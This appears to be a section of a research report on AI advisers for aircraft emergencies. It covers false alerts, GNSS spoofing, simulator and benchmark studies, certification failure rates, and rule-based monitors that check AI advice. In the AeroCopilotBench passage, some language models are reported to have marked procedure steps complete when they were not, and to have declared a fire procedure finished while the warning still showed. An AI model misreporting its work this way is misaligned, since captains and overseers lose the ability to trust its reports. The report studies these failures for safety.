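Don Bateman, who created Honeywell's look-ahead system, told FlightGlobal that errors in the terrain, airport and obstacle database typically caused about two-thirds of unwanted warnings. Honeywell corrected the data three times a year and supplied the updates free. Bateman considered even one false alert too many because "it hurts us, the credibility of the warning".

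One of Honeywell's software upgrades reduced both false alarms and missed warnings. It cut false alarms caused by noise in the satellite position, and it extended protection, which had stopped one nautical mile short of the runway, to within a quarter of a mile. A Mexicana Airbus A319 without the upgrade had clipped power lines 0.6 miles from the runway at Zacatecas in Mexico, and its crew received no alert. Better data allowed the designers to reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving a threshold could only have reduced one by increasing the other.

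### When the position itself is false

False terrain warnings have since returned because of the same dependence on position data. Militaries transmit fake satellite signals to divert drones and missiles, a practice called spoofing, and airliners also receive these signals. *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Tong and Churchill, 2024) describes an American Airlines Boeing 777 over Pakistan whose crew heard "pull up!" at 32,000 feet, far above the terrain. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt) links the spread of such warnings to routes near conflicts in the Middle East and around the Baltic and Black Seas.

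A false position can cause missed warnings as well as false alarms. The pilots' federation IFALPA (2025) explains that the look-ahead function takes the raw satellite position directly. The function may therefore compare the aircraft with the wrong part of the map and give no warning near high ground, even if the aircraft's other position sources are still accurate.

When a terrain warning sounds at 32,000 feet, the altimeter gives the crew an independent reason to dismiss it. They have no such easy check on approach, when the aircraft is meant to be near the ground. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency counted about 6,000 satellite-navigation spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes a belief that actual events are 50 times more frequent than reports. In July 2026, the agency's *GNSS Jamming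 and Spoofing* (2026) still listed terrain-warning anomalies among the effects of such interference.

Other alerts may not confirm a warning as strongly as they seem to. IATA, the airlines' trade association, says that flight management computers, terrain warnings and the position reports that aircraft broadcast to one another all use satellite navigation. If several of these raise alerts together, a single bad satellite signal may be the cause. An AI system could check for this by comparing the satellite position with the aircraft's other position sources, but only if it receives each one separately.

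### How often crews follow collision-avoidance commands

The benefit of the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) depends heavily on whether pilots follow its commands to climb, descend or level off. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews simulations in which TCAS reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carried it, and by a factor of about 62 when both carried it and both crews responded.

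TCAS has also produced more nuisance alerts as traffic has become denser, especially near busy airports. Its rules project both aircraft along straight paths, and changing one rule can have effects that are hard to predict. The newer ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of penalties computed in advance. Its designers assigned a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to giving, strengthening or reversing a command, so the calculation itself weighs missed threats against unnecessary alerts. As a result, when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the system may wait until it is clearer which will pass above the other. Katz and colleagues say designers also measure how often alerts occur in encounters that were never dangerous, because such alerts may tire pilots and make them distrustful.

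Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours, to see how crews respond to collision-avoidance commands. They examined 1,176 first commands that lasted at least eight seconds and judged the response in two ways. The strict method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. The lenient method allowed five seconds for the pilot to react and then a normal rate of acceleration.

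| | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Correct after 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite direction after 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |

*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, SKYbrary's summary of the study, gives the figures for the opposite direction. The strict and lenient methods produce different results partly because an aircraft takes time to change its vertical speed. A pilot in level flight who reacts to a descend command after five seconds needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate, and narrowly fails the strict test. An aircraft that was climbing needs longer. Under the lenient method, a further 31% of crews were moving the right way after eight seconds but too gently.

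Even so, little more than half of responses were correct after 12 seconds by either method. For commands to climb or descend, the share never exceeded 33% by either method. Airline crews generally did better than cargo, business and military crews.

The radar study did not examine the reasons for pilots' responses, so these figures measure compliance but do not directly measure trust. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed*, based on a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, found that the main reason for not following a command was that the crew had seen the other aircraft (45%). According to *TCAS RA Survey*, about 15% of the pilots who had received a command had been in an event where the crew did not follow it. The radar data suggest a much higher rate of incorrect responses, perhaps because pilots who climb too gently believe they have complied.

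Looking out of the window is an independent check on a command from the collision-avoidance system (TCAS), but it can mislead because the crew may have spotted a different aircraft. If both aircraft have received commands, their systems also coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends, and a crew that does something else disrupts that coordination. In the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS command. Procedures now give the TCAS command priority.

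### A target for false alarms

Designers should set the false-alarm rate of an AI warning system according to how rare the fault is and what the alert asks the crew to do. If the alert calls for something risky or hard to reverse, such as shutting down an engine, most alerts need to be true. For nine in ten to be true, false alarms must be about nine times rarer than the fault. If the action carries little risk and failing to warn could kill everyone aboard, as with terrain warnings, a much lower share of true alerts is acceptable, provided crews have practised the response.

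The target has to hold in the conditions where crews will need the system, so developers must measure false alarms and misses separately for flights with several failures and damaged sensors. If the system can no longer detect a fault because it has lost a sensor, the display should show this. Otherwise the crew may assume that no warning means no fault.

The system must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. On the 737 MAX, one sensor produced a stall warning and two disagreement alerts. Software that treated these as three independent signs of trouble would report near certainty from a single doubtful reading. Before combining alerts into a diagnosis, the system needs a record of which sensors, power supplies and computers each alert depends on. The crew also needs to see which of their remaining instruments do not depend on the same components.

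## How AI advisers have performed in simulated emergencies

The calculations so far have used invented figures for how often an AI adviser is right. Measured figures are scarce, and most come from two studies. In one, pilots used two different assistants in a flight simulator, and in the other, language models carried out emergency procedures with no pilot present.

### Two assistants at a mountain airport

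In a 2025 experiment reported in *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues recruited 23 pilots to fly a simulated Beech G36, a single-engine light aircraft. Each pilot flew alone with one of two randomly assigned assistants and did not know which one the researchers had built.

Their own system, LISA, tracks the aircraft's position, speed, engine readings and fuel, and compares them with reports of past accidents and near-accidents. It uses fixed rules and machine learning. When it detects a danger, it gives a short spoken and written alert without being asked.

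The other assistant was Claude 3 Opus, a large language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers connected it to a searchable library of aircraft manuals, flying videos and airport information, which included the documents LISA used. It answered only when a pilot typed or spoke a question. The researchers encouraged pilots to use it but did not require them to.

Both flights began at Telluride, high in the Colorado mountains, in an aircraft at its maximum weight. The researchers set the temperature to 39°C, which made the air as thin as it normally is at about 14,000 feet. A light wind favoured taking off to the east, a dangerous choice because the runway slopes uphill in that direction and leads into a closed canyon. Pilots had unlimited time to plan and could consult the aircraft's handbook.

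In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed before take-off. The only sign was that it turned at 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. To pass, a pilot had to abandon the take-off.

The researchers then told the pilots about the engine and started the second scenario, in which the aircraft had no faults. Pilots had to choose a runway, raise the flaps and keep up their speed while climbing slowly to 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains. They had two attempts. The flap setting was easy to get wrong, because many pilots learn in training aircraft that take off better with the flaps slightly lowered. The correct setting for the G36 was in its 419-page handbook.

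| | With LISA | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: abandoned the take-off | 80% | 0% |
| Scenario 2: climbed above the mountains | 100% | 36% |

The language-model group had eleven pilots, so 36% is four pilots. The results exclude anyone who declined to fly, so the LISA percentages may be based on fewer than twelve pilots. The groups are small, but the difference between them is too large to attribute to chance. Even if only ten LISA pilots flew the second scenario, all seven failures would fall in the language-model group by chance less than once in 300 times.

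### Wrong advice that the pilots already believed

Nine of the eleven pilots with the language model did not consult it in the second scenario. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to frustration and a loss of trust. Both may have contributed, but the study recorded only what the pilots did, and many also found the answers too long. A pilot who thinks an adviser is accurate may still ignore it if its answers take too long to read.

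The two pilots who kept using the model received false advice about the flaps and crashed. Researchers call this kind of false answer a hallucination. The model used a rule that holds for most training aircraft but not for the G36, although the G36 manual was in its library.

Most of the pilots held the same mistaken belief as the model, for much the same reason. If a pilot had doubts about the flaps and asked the model, it would have confirmed their first guess. Two alerts that share a sensor have the same problem, but here the shared source was a piece of general flying knowledge.

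The numbers alone do not show that the advice caused the two crashes. Seven of the eleven pilots failed the scenario, most of them without asking the model anything. If neither pilot who used the model recovered on a second attempt, then both of them failed and four of the nine who ignored it succeeded. There is a 38% chance that two pilots picked at random from the eleven would both have failed. The better evidence is that lowered flaps reduced the aircraft's climb in air where it could barely climb at all.

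### Why LISA did better

The two assistants differed in so many ways that the experiment cannot show which difference mattered most. LISA gave short messages and had live data from the simulator, while the language model had a written description of the aircraft and the route. LISA also drew on past accidents, and the researchers modelled the scenarios on real accidents, so the test provides little evidence of how LISA would handle an unprecedented failure.

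The most important difference was probably that LISA gave alerts without being asked. In the first scenario, a pilot who had not noticed the low engine speed had no reason to ask about it, so a system that only answered questions could not help. A language model that monitored the engine and gave short alerts might have done as well as LISA, but no group flew with one.

No group flew without an assistant, so the results cannot show whether the language model made pilots less safe than they would have been alone or simply failed to help them.

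The first scenario also could not show whether LISA would give false alarms. An assistant that told every pilot to abandon every take-off would have scored perfectly, but pilots on real flights would soon have learned to ignore it. In the second scenario, LISA's alerts had to do more than tell pilots to abandon the take-off, because the pilots needed to take off and climb. But both scenarios were dangerous, and the study included no ordinary flight on which LISA should have given no alert.

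LISA's developers ran the test themselves, using a desktop simulator with no motion and little peripheral view. Private pilots were over-represented among the volunteers, and airline pilots were under-represented. The pilots faced one hidden engine fault and then a difficult take-off in an aircraft with no faults, so neither scenario involved a cascade of failures. In a cascade, an airline crew already has more alerts than it can read, and unprompted advice would have to compete with them.

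One pilot in the LISA group, who was new to flying, deliberately ignored its advice and afterwards blamed it for not preventing the accidents.

### Language models in the role of pilot monitoring

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without human pilots. The benchmark gives a language model the role of pilot monitoring in a software cockpit. An imaginary captain flies the aircraft and describes the problem at the start. The model then reads instruments and sets switches and levers until it declares the procedure finished or reaches a limit of 48 turns.

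The 73 tasks cover emergencies in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper Seminole. The emergencies include engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that will not extend. The researchers wrote the rules for each task from the manufacturer's handbook. Some facts, such as whether a fire is still burning, are hidden from the model, and it can change them only by taking the right steps.

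Each task has a set of goals for the final state of the aircraft, some of which the researchers mark as critical. The tasks also have a total of 259 safety rules that apply throughout. For example, the model must never shut down the working engine. A run counts as a success only if the model meets every goal and breaks no safety rule, and correcting a violation later does not cancel it. The researchers call the share of successful runs the safety-gated success rate.

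Twelve models were each run on every task three times, for 219 runs per model. The table shows the four best performers and the weakest.

| Model | Success | Tasks solved in all three runs | Runs with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
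| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

The success rate is strict, because a run can fail even when the model meets every critical goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol met all the critical goals in about 97% of its runs, and most of its failures came from omitting some other required step. Such omissions accounted for two-thirds of the failed runs across all 12 models. In almost all the rest, the model missed a critical goal. Only 20 of the 1,604 failed runs completed the task but broke a safety rule.

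How much an omitted step matters depends on what it is and whether anyone notices. A captain might well catch a switch in the wrong position. But the pilot monitoring is there so that the captain can concentrate on flying, and is little help if the captain has to check every switch afterwards.

### Some emergencies fail again and again

GPT-5.6-sol solved 39 of the 73 tasks in all three runs. If it had the same 72.6% chance of success on every task and each run were independent, it would be expected to do so on about 28 tasks (0.726³, or about 38%). The 39 tasks account for 117 of its 159 successful runs. On the other 34 tasks, it succeeded in 42 of 102 runs, or 41%.

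The model was dependable on about half the tasks and failed more than half the time on the rest. Its reliability could differ sharply from one emergency to another.

| Emergency | Aircraft | GPT-5.6-sol's successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure in flight | Seminole | 35 of 36 |
| Alternator failure | Seminole | 14 of 15 |
| Electrical fire in flight | Cessna | 14 of 30 |
| Engine fire in flight | Cessna | 6 of 6 |
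| Engine fire in flight | Seminole | 1 of 12 |

A Seminole pilot who had practised engine failures with this model would have very good reason to trust it, but that experience would be almost no guide if the engine caught fire. The pilot could not tell from the model's manner that the fire was different. Gemini-3.5-flash, a weaker model overall, succeeded in 8 of 12 runs on the same engine fire, so an overall ranking does not show which model to trust in a given emergency either.

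Besides these repeated failures, the models made mistakes that appeared in only some runs. In 22 of 25 recorded cases where GPT-5.6-sol left out a required step, it carried out that step in another run of the same task. A designer could catch many such omissions by running the model several times and comparing the results, but this would not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

### A live fire warning taken for a leftover

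Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs of four models whose reasoning they could see. The most common failure was inconsistency. In 54.4% of the runs, the model skipped a step it had taken in another run of the same kind of emergency and gave no reason. In 39.1%, the model gave a reason for doing something that conflicted with the handbook.

Other models listed a step in their plans but never carried it out, or their final reports marked a step as complete when it was not. A captain who relied on such a report could believe a switch was off when it was still on.

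In the Cessna's electrical fires, a model that wrongly assumes the fire is out can take several dangerous actions. To put out the fire, the model must cut off all electrical power, including a standby battery, close the cabin vents and use the extinguisher. The fire warning then disappears. Only then may the model restore power and open the vents to clear the smoke, because electricity and fresh air could feed a fire that is still burning.

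In one run, deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery armed because it judged that this was the battery's normal setting, so the fire kept burning. The model checked the warning panel five times, and it showed an electrical fire each time. The model reasoned that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things". It opened the vents, switched the power back on and declared the procedure complete with the warning still showing.

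In another run, qwen3.7-max described the same kind of warning as probably "latched", meaning it had stayed on after the fire was out. Some real warnings do latch, but this one was correct and was the model's only evidence about the fire. Nine of the 12 models failed every electrical-fire run.

A crew could make the same mistake on their own, as the pilots who dismissed true terrain warnings did. But an AI adviser interprets the warning for the crew. If it wrongly tells them that the fire is out and the warning light just hasn't cleared, pilots who want to believe it may not check again.

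### Reasonable ideas about the wrong aircraft

Many of the mistakes for which models gave reasons came, like the flap advice at Telluride, from following an idea that sounds right in general but is wrong for the aircraft at hand. When a Seminole's engine catches fire, the handbook tells the pilot to open the cowl flap, a small door that lets air out of the engine compartment. Three of the four models closed it in 29 of their 36 runs, to starve the fire of oxygen.

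During an electrical fault, all four models left on a part of the Cessna's avionics that the handbook says to switch off, on the grounds that the pilot would need it to navigate and communicate. In the propeller-overspeed tasks, three models shut down an engine that the handbook says to keep running.

Errors for which a model states a reason may be more likely to persist as models improve than errors without one. Among the four models, the weakest missed a goal or broke a safety rule 526 times without giving a reason, and the strongest did so 114 times. The number of failures with a stated reason varied much less, from 117 to 164. Across all 12 models, each ten-point gain in overall success went with a gain of about four points on tasks where models shared the same mistaken reasons and about twelve points on the other tasks.

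Models released since this test are stronger and will probably forget fewer steps. The pattern suggests that greater general ability does less to correct a plausible belief about the wrong aircraft, which is also the kind of mistake a pilot is likely to share.

A good score on a written test does not guarantee good performance in an emergency. Six of the models took a multiple-choice exam of 1,200 aviation questions and got between 74% and 89% right. Two models with about the same exam score differed in performance by more than a factor of two in the simulated cockpit.

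### Would a handbook help?

The models in the benchmark had to recall each procedure from memory because the software gave them no emergency checklists and no way to look one up. They were also told not to ask the captain questions. An actual adviser would have the manual, so the scores probably underestimate what these models could do in a well-designed product. For example, a line in the manual reading "cowl flap open" should correct a model that would otherwise close it.

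Other work suggests that reference documents considerably improve a language model's reports but do not eliminate false statements. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) combines a classifier trained to identify engine faults with a language model that writes reports on them. The researchers gave the language model an engineering table of how parts fail and what follows. Its reports then covered 71% of the relevant causal chain, up from 34%, and the rate of hallucinations fell by about a fifth. Most of the remaining false statements cited, as evidence, sensors that the underlying analysis had not flagged.

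The language model reached the same conclusion as the classifier more than 94% of the time, with or without the table. The researchers consider this agreement a strength, which it is when the classifier is right.

At Telluride, the language model had the manual in its library and still gave the wrong flap setting. Its search may have missed the right page, or the model may have found the page and not used it. *DiagFlowBench* (2026) removes the need to search by giving the model the whole procedure. It uses invented conversations to test industrial maintenance advisers on questions that depart from the written procedure. Restricting the models to documented steps stopped them from making steps up, but they chose real steps that did not suit the situation.

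That failure would be harder for a crew to spot than an invented step, since a pilot who checks the advice against the manual will find it there word for word. It is also the likely failure when two faults interact, as on the Thomas Cook flight, because each checklist assumes that the rest of the aircraft works.

### Assistants that pilots have tried

A few projects have given pilots in larger aircraft advice from language models. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a simulated Airbus A320neo. When a master warning or caution comes on, the system collects the ECAM messages, flight data, weather and a list of nearby airports, and searches the aircraft's manuals for the ten most relevant passages. It passes all of this to the model, which writes short advice. The pilot can then ask further questions.

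Three professional pilots tried the AI assistant in two simulated emergencies. In the first, fuel in the two wings became unbalanced on a flight from Miami to San Francisco. The assistant identified a possible leak and ranked the airports where the aircraft could land. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in bad weather. The assistant advised the pilot to continue the approach and land, despite weaker brakes and flight controls, because more systems might fail if the aircraft stayed in the air.

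The second situation, in which airliner pilots face several alerts and have little time, is close to the emergencies most relevant to this report. But the researchers collected opinions and did not measure performance. The pilots liked the advice on where to land and wanted to talk to the system instead of typing. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster, but they caution that this is not necessarily a sign of success; a pilot who follows bad advice may also finish quickly.

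The same Stanford laboratory has since run a larger trial with the US Air Force. Beach (2026), in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, describes an assistant on a tablet that searches checklists and manuals within seconds. Twenty-four pilots from the Air Force's test pilot school flew a real Learjet through two scenarios with failures that were hard to interpret, once with the assistant and once without. The Telluride experiment had no such comparison with unaided pilots. In January 2026 the team was still analysing the results. Test pilots are unusually skilled at diagnosing aircraft faults, so an assistant might help them less than it would help other pilots, or they might be better at catching its mistakes.

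*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a system for guiding pilots who have no attention left. The system estimates a pilot's workload by measuring blood flow in the brain with light sensors, and a language model adjusts how much guidance to give and whether to show or speak it. Three expert pilots helped the researchers decide when the system should switch between visual and audio guidance and how much information it should give. Eight licensed pilots then tried it in virtual reality while preparing a Black Hawk helicopter for flight. Preparing for a flight is not an emergency, so the trial does not show how well startled pilots would take in such guidance.

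### Airline crews and several failures at once

Researchers have tested AI advisers with airline pilots and in emergencies, but these trials have not measured whether the advisers help a two-pilot airline crew make better decisions when several failures happen at once.

Each trial lacked part of that combination. DLR (2025), the German Aerospace Center, reports that seven two-pilot crews from European airlines used an app to choose a diversion airport in a simulator, but after a single technical problem. CORDIS reports that 21 commercial pilots in the AIR-DA trials flew three phases of flight with and without the assistant, but the phases did not centre on system failures. The five professionals who tried FOCUS after a simulated lightning strike each flew alone. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that four test pilots faced simulated emergencies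 in flight, but in a light aircraft.

A second pilot could improve or worsen the results. The pilot monitoring could read the advice while the other flew, which the lone pilots at Telluride could not do. But Skitka found that a second person did not significantly reduce errors with an automated aid, and an adviser that spoke during a cascade might interrupt the pilots' own discussion.

Small trials also tend to miss an adviser's mistakes. Suppose an adviser gives bad advice in 5% of emergencies (an invented figure) and seven crews each face one emergency. There is a 70% chance (0.95⁷) that no crew receives bad advice. The crews would then probably be impressed, but the researchers wouldn't have learned whether crews can catch the adviser's mistakes. To find out, they would have to include wrong advice on purpose, as earlier researchers did with the false engine fire.

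## Showing in advance that the system can be relied on

A trial with seven crews can easily miss an advisory system's mistakes, yet a manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the system is safe before any airline flies it. Engineers call the evidence of safety "assurance". Systems whose failure could do more harm need more of it.

### Severity and permitted failure rates

Engineers list the ways in which each function of an aircraft could fail and judge how each failure would affect the aircraft and everyone aboard. The worse the effect, the more rarely it may occur. American and European guidance for airliners gives these limits for the three most serious grades:

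| Grade | Typical effect | Highest average rate | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | C |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or a crew under too much strain to work reliably | 1 in 10 million flight hours | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | A |

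The development assurance level determines how rigorously the manufacturer must specify, review and test the software and electronics that perform a function. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is.

A warning system can fail by giving no alert or by giving a misleading one. Neither failure has a fixed severity rating. Under the FAA's circular on flight crew alerting, designers should assess the failure of a function together with the failure of its alert, because a missing alert does harm only when there is something to warn about.

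Suppose that a fault arises once in 100,000 flight hours and destroys the aircraft unless an alert prompts the crew to act. (This figure and those in the later calculations are invented.) The fault and a missing alert must not coincide more than once in a billion flight hours, so the system must not miss more than one such fault in 10,000. A system that detected 99% of these faults would miss one in 100, which is 100 times too many.

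A misleading alert can do harm even when the aircraft has no fault. If an AI adviser tells the crew of a twin-engine airliner to shut down a working engine in cruise, the aircraft can still fly on the other one, and engineers might grade the error as major. If the other engine has already failed, the same advice is catastrophic. If there is one engine failure per 100,000 hours and the crew always follows the advice, the adviser must not name the wrong engine in more than one of every 10,000 engine failures.

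That limit becomes much looser if the engineers assume pilots will catch the adviser's mistakes. If they expect pilots to reject 99% of wrong advice, the adviser is allowed to be wrong in one engine failure in 100. The safety case then depends on how much the crew trusts the system. In the experiment with the false fire message, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, even though they knew they should check the message first.

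### Three billion hours

If a system fails at random at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*rT*). This chance falls to 5% when *T* equals ln(20)/*r*, or about 3/*r*, so testers who see no failures in that time can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*.

Major failures are limited to one in 100,000 hours, and testing whether a system meets that limit takes 300,000 hours. The test takes 30 million hours for hazardous failures and 3 billion for catastrophic ones. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need more than 1,600 years to fly 3 billion hours. One failure during the test would lengthen it by more than half, and a significant change to the software would mean starting again.

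Simulation can shorten testing enormously because testers can skip the uneventful hours. To show that an adviser names the wrong engine less than once in 10,000 engine failures, they need about 30,000 simulated failures without a mistake, which a computer could run in days. However, the simulated failures have to resemble real ones. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the bad sensor reading and the alerts that came with it, and repeating the same tests would not have covered them.

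For now, shorter tests are enough to reveal language models' errors. The best model in *AeroCopilotBench* failed more than a quarter of its runs.

### Combinations that nobody has seen

An aircraft with 200 possible faults has 19,900 possible pairs of faults and about 1.3 million groups of three. Testing each pair in both orders and in five phases of flight would require 199,000 tests.

Any particular combination of faults is extremely rare, but combinations as a whole are much less so. If each of the 200 faults arises independently once in 100,000 hours and flights last five hours, a given pair will occur on about one flight in 400 million, but some pair will occur on about one flight in 20,000. An airline group that makes a million flights a year would see about 50 double faults, nearly all of them different, and recordings of those flights would contain no examples of more than 99% of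 the possible pairs. For a system trained on the recordings, almost every later double fault would therefore be a new combination.

Systems that share a pump or a generator fail together more often than they would by chance, which makes some combinations of faults easier to foresee. Many other combinations hardly matter, since a broken reading light does not change how a crew should handle a fuel leak. Developers can use diagrams of the aircraft's wiring and hydraulics to find pairs of systems that share a supply, add pairs whose checklists conflict, and simulate each pair failing together. This method depends on faults following the diagrams, and developers could not have used any diagram to predict the paths of the engine fragments on Qantas 32.

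A learned system can sometimes handle a pair of faults that was not in its training data, if each fault produces the same readings and calls for the same actions as it would alone. The Thomas Cook crew had a harder pair, because the first fault changed the consequences of following the checklist for the second. Developers should keep some pairs of this kind out of the training data and use them only for testing, since good results on pairs the system was trained on would be little evidence of how it handles others.

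### Learning assurance

Engineers treat programming mistakes in conventional flight software as design errors and control them through the way they develop the software, rather than by testing it for three billion hours. *ARP6983 / ED-324*, a draft standard that the American body SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are developing together, starts from the fact that this method does not fit machine learning. Their 2025 presentation to an FAA meeting, also titled *ARP6983 / ED-324*, explains that people design conventional software so that others can understand it, audit it and trace its source code back to the requirements. Training produces a model whose inner design people cannot directly understand or trace in this way.

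An engineer can trace an A320's low-fluid caution to the rule that triggers it below 3.5 litres, the requirement behind that rule and the test that confirms it. A trained classifier might recognise a fluid leak using thousands of numerical weights, none of which represents 3.5 litres or a leak.

Learning assurance adds the missing checks on a model's data and training. For a classifier that detects hydraulic leaks, the developers would specify which leaks it must find and on which aircraft. They would then record where each flight recording came from, check that it was labelled correctly, and show that the collection covers the range of temperatures, altitudes and leak sizes. They would test the model on recordings kept out of training, test it with added noise and missing sensors, and then freeze it so that it cannot change in service. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European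 Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explains that learning assurance is needed because a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it.

Even well-documented data can be missing cases. If no recording contains a leak together with a failed generator, the recordings held back for testing will not contain one either, and the model may pass every test without being tested on that combination. The draft industry standard also judges a model by its measured performance against an agreed error threshold. Engineers therefore have to work out how much testing is needed to show that the model meets the threshold, a calculation they could avoid when they relied on tracing requirements.

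### Limits on where the system may operate

A developer who cannot cover every situation can declare the conditions in which the learned part of the system must work as expected. These conditions are called the operational design domain. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the domain also guides how developers select and prepare training data. MAA (2025), a notice from the British military's aviation regulator, recommends that early machine-learning systems use fixed models inside such a domain.

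A declared limit protects the crew only if something detects when the aircraft has crossed it. Checking that each reading is within its normal range is easy but weak, because a new combination of faults may leave every individual reading normal. A better detector compares the whole pattern of readings with the training data, though it will still miss some unfamiliar patterns and flag some familiar ones.

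Suppose that 30% of emergencies lie outside the domain, and that an adviser is right 95% of the time inside it and 50% of the time outside. Without a detector, the adviser is right in 81.5% of emergencies. A detector that rejects 90% of the outside cases, and wrongly rejects 5% of the inside ones, raises the accuracy of the advice that reaches the crew to 93%, but leaves the crew with no advice in about 30% of emergencies. Most of these will be the unusual ones, in which the crew most wants help. Withholding bad advice is still worthwhile, but it means airlines must keep training crews to manage without the adviser.

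### A simpler monitor beside the AI

Designers can also place a small program between the AI and the crew to check the AI's advice against a few fixed rules. If the advice breaks a rule, the program blocks it, and the crew still has the ordinary alerts. Otherwise, the program passes the advice on. One rule might block any recommendation to shut down an engine while the other is producing no thrust. If an AI adviser on TransAsia 235 had recommended shutting down engine 1, which was still working, this rule would have blocked the advice, because engine 2's propeller was already feathered and producing no thrust.

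The monitor is simple enough for engineers to trace and test in the conventional way, so they can develop it to a higher assurance level than the AI. But it detects only the dangers that its rules cover. It could not check whether a diagnosis of a leak was right, and a rule that is sound in ordinary flight may block the correct action in an emergency that its author did not foresee.

The protection also depends on the monitor failing for different reasons from the AI. If the AI is wrong in one emergency in 100 and an independent monitor catches 99% of its errors, bad advice reaches the crew in one emergency in 10,000. If one in ten of the AI's errors has a cause that also makes the monitor miss it, such as a false reading that both use, bad advice reaches the crew in about one emergency in 900.

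An adviser needs sensors and electrical power that survive the failures it is meant to diagnose. It should not run only on an electrical network that an engine failure is likely to disable, and at least some of its sensors should be separate from those the affected systems use. This separation adds weight and cost, and it does not protect against a cause that affects every sensor, such as the ice on Air France 447.

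When the adviser has lost too many readings to make a diagnosis, it has to show this clearly. Otherwise a blank screen could mean that it has found no fault, that it cannot make a diagnosis or that it has stopped working. A frozen computer cannot report its own failure, so the display should remove the last diagnosis whenever the adviser stops sending a regular signal. Even with these measures, the adviser can report only the limits that it or its monitor detects.

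### One blocked probe

An example shows how these protections work together. An airliner is climbing through 10,000 feet with the autopilot holding 280 knots when a blockage seals the left airspeed probe, trapping the air inside. The outside pressure falls as the aircraft climbs, so the left computer calculates a rising speed. The autopilot uses the same computer, so it raises the nose to slow the aircraft. About 3,000 feet higher, the computer shows 350 knots and an overspeed warning sounds. The actual speed is now 200 knots and falling, and the separate sensors that measure angle of attack trigger a stall warning.

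The crew has contradictory stall and overspeed warnings and asks the AI adviser which to believe. The adviser also takes its speed from the left computer. It finds a high speed, an overspeed warning and an autopilot trying to slow the aircraft, and concludes that the stall warning is false. It recommends reducing thrust, which would bring the stall sooner.

False sensor readings can endanger the aircraft itself. In 1996, a blocked probe gave a Birgenair Boeing 757 a false airspeed reading. The autopilot raised the nose in response, the aircraft stalled, and all 189 people aboard died.

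In this design, a single failure, the blocked probe, causes both the autopilot's error and the adviser's. If the probe blocks once in 100,000 hours, the two errors coincide that often, which is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophe. A careless safety assessment could make the design look acceptable by treating the errors as independent. If the adviser gives misleading advice one time in 10,000, multiplying the two rates gives once in a billion hours, exactly the limit.

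A range check would not catch the error, since the aircraft can reach 350 knots. A detector that compared readings with one another could catch it, because no airliner gains speed while climbing so steeply at that thrust. A rule-based monitor could compare the left speed with the right and standby speeds, which have their own probes, and block all advice based on speed if they disagreed.

If ice had blocked every probe, the comparison might fail, and the adviser would need other evidence. Ground speed from satellite navigation would be falling while the indicated airspeed rose, and the angle-of-attack sensors would support the stall warning. The adviser should then state plainly that the airspeed is unreliable and that it cannot settle anything that depends on airspeed. The crew could then disconnect the autopilot and set a known safe nose angle and thrust, a procedure that pilots already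 learn.

### What Europe proposes

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Level | Relation between the AI and the person | Possible use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to decisions | Sorts recordings for investigators after the flight |
| 1A | Adds to the information a person has | Highlights a hydraulic reading that is drifting |
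| 1B | Supports a person's decision | Names a likely leak and ranks the airports within reach |
| 2A | Carries out assigned tasks under direction | Closes the valves on a checklist when a pilot orders it |
| 2B | Works towards a shared goal and can redivide the tasks | Takes over fuel balancing when the crew becomes overloaded |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human involvement at the time | Lands the aircraft if both pilots are incapacitated |

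Most of the advisers that pilots have tried so far are Level 1B. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that the real break with existing automation comes between Levels 2A and 2B, when the software begins to negotiate and take the initiative. No civil aircraft had such a system when the paper was published.

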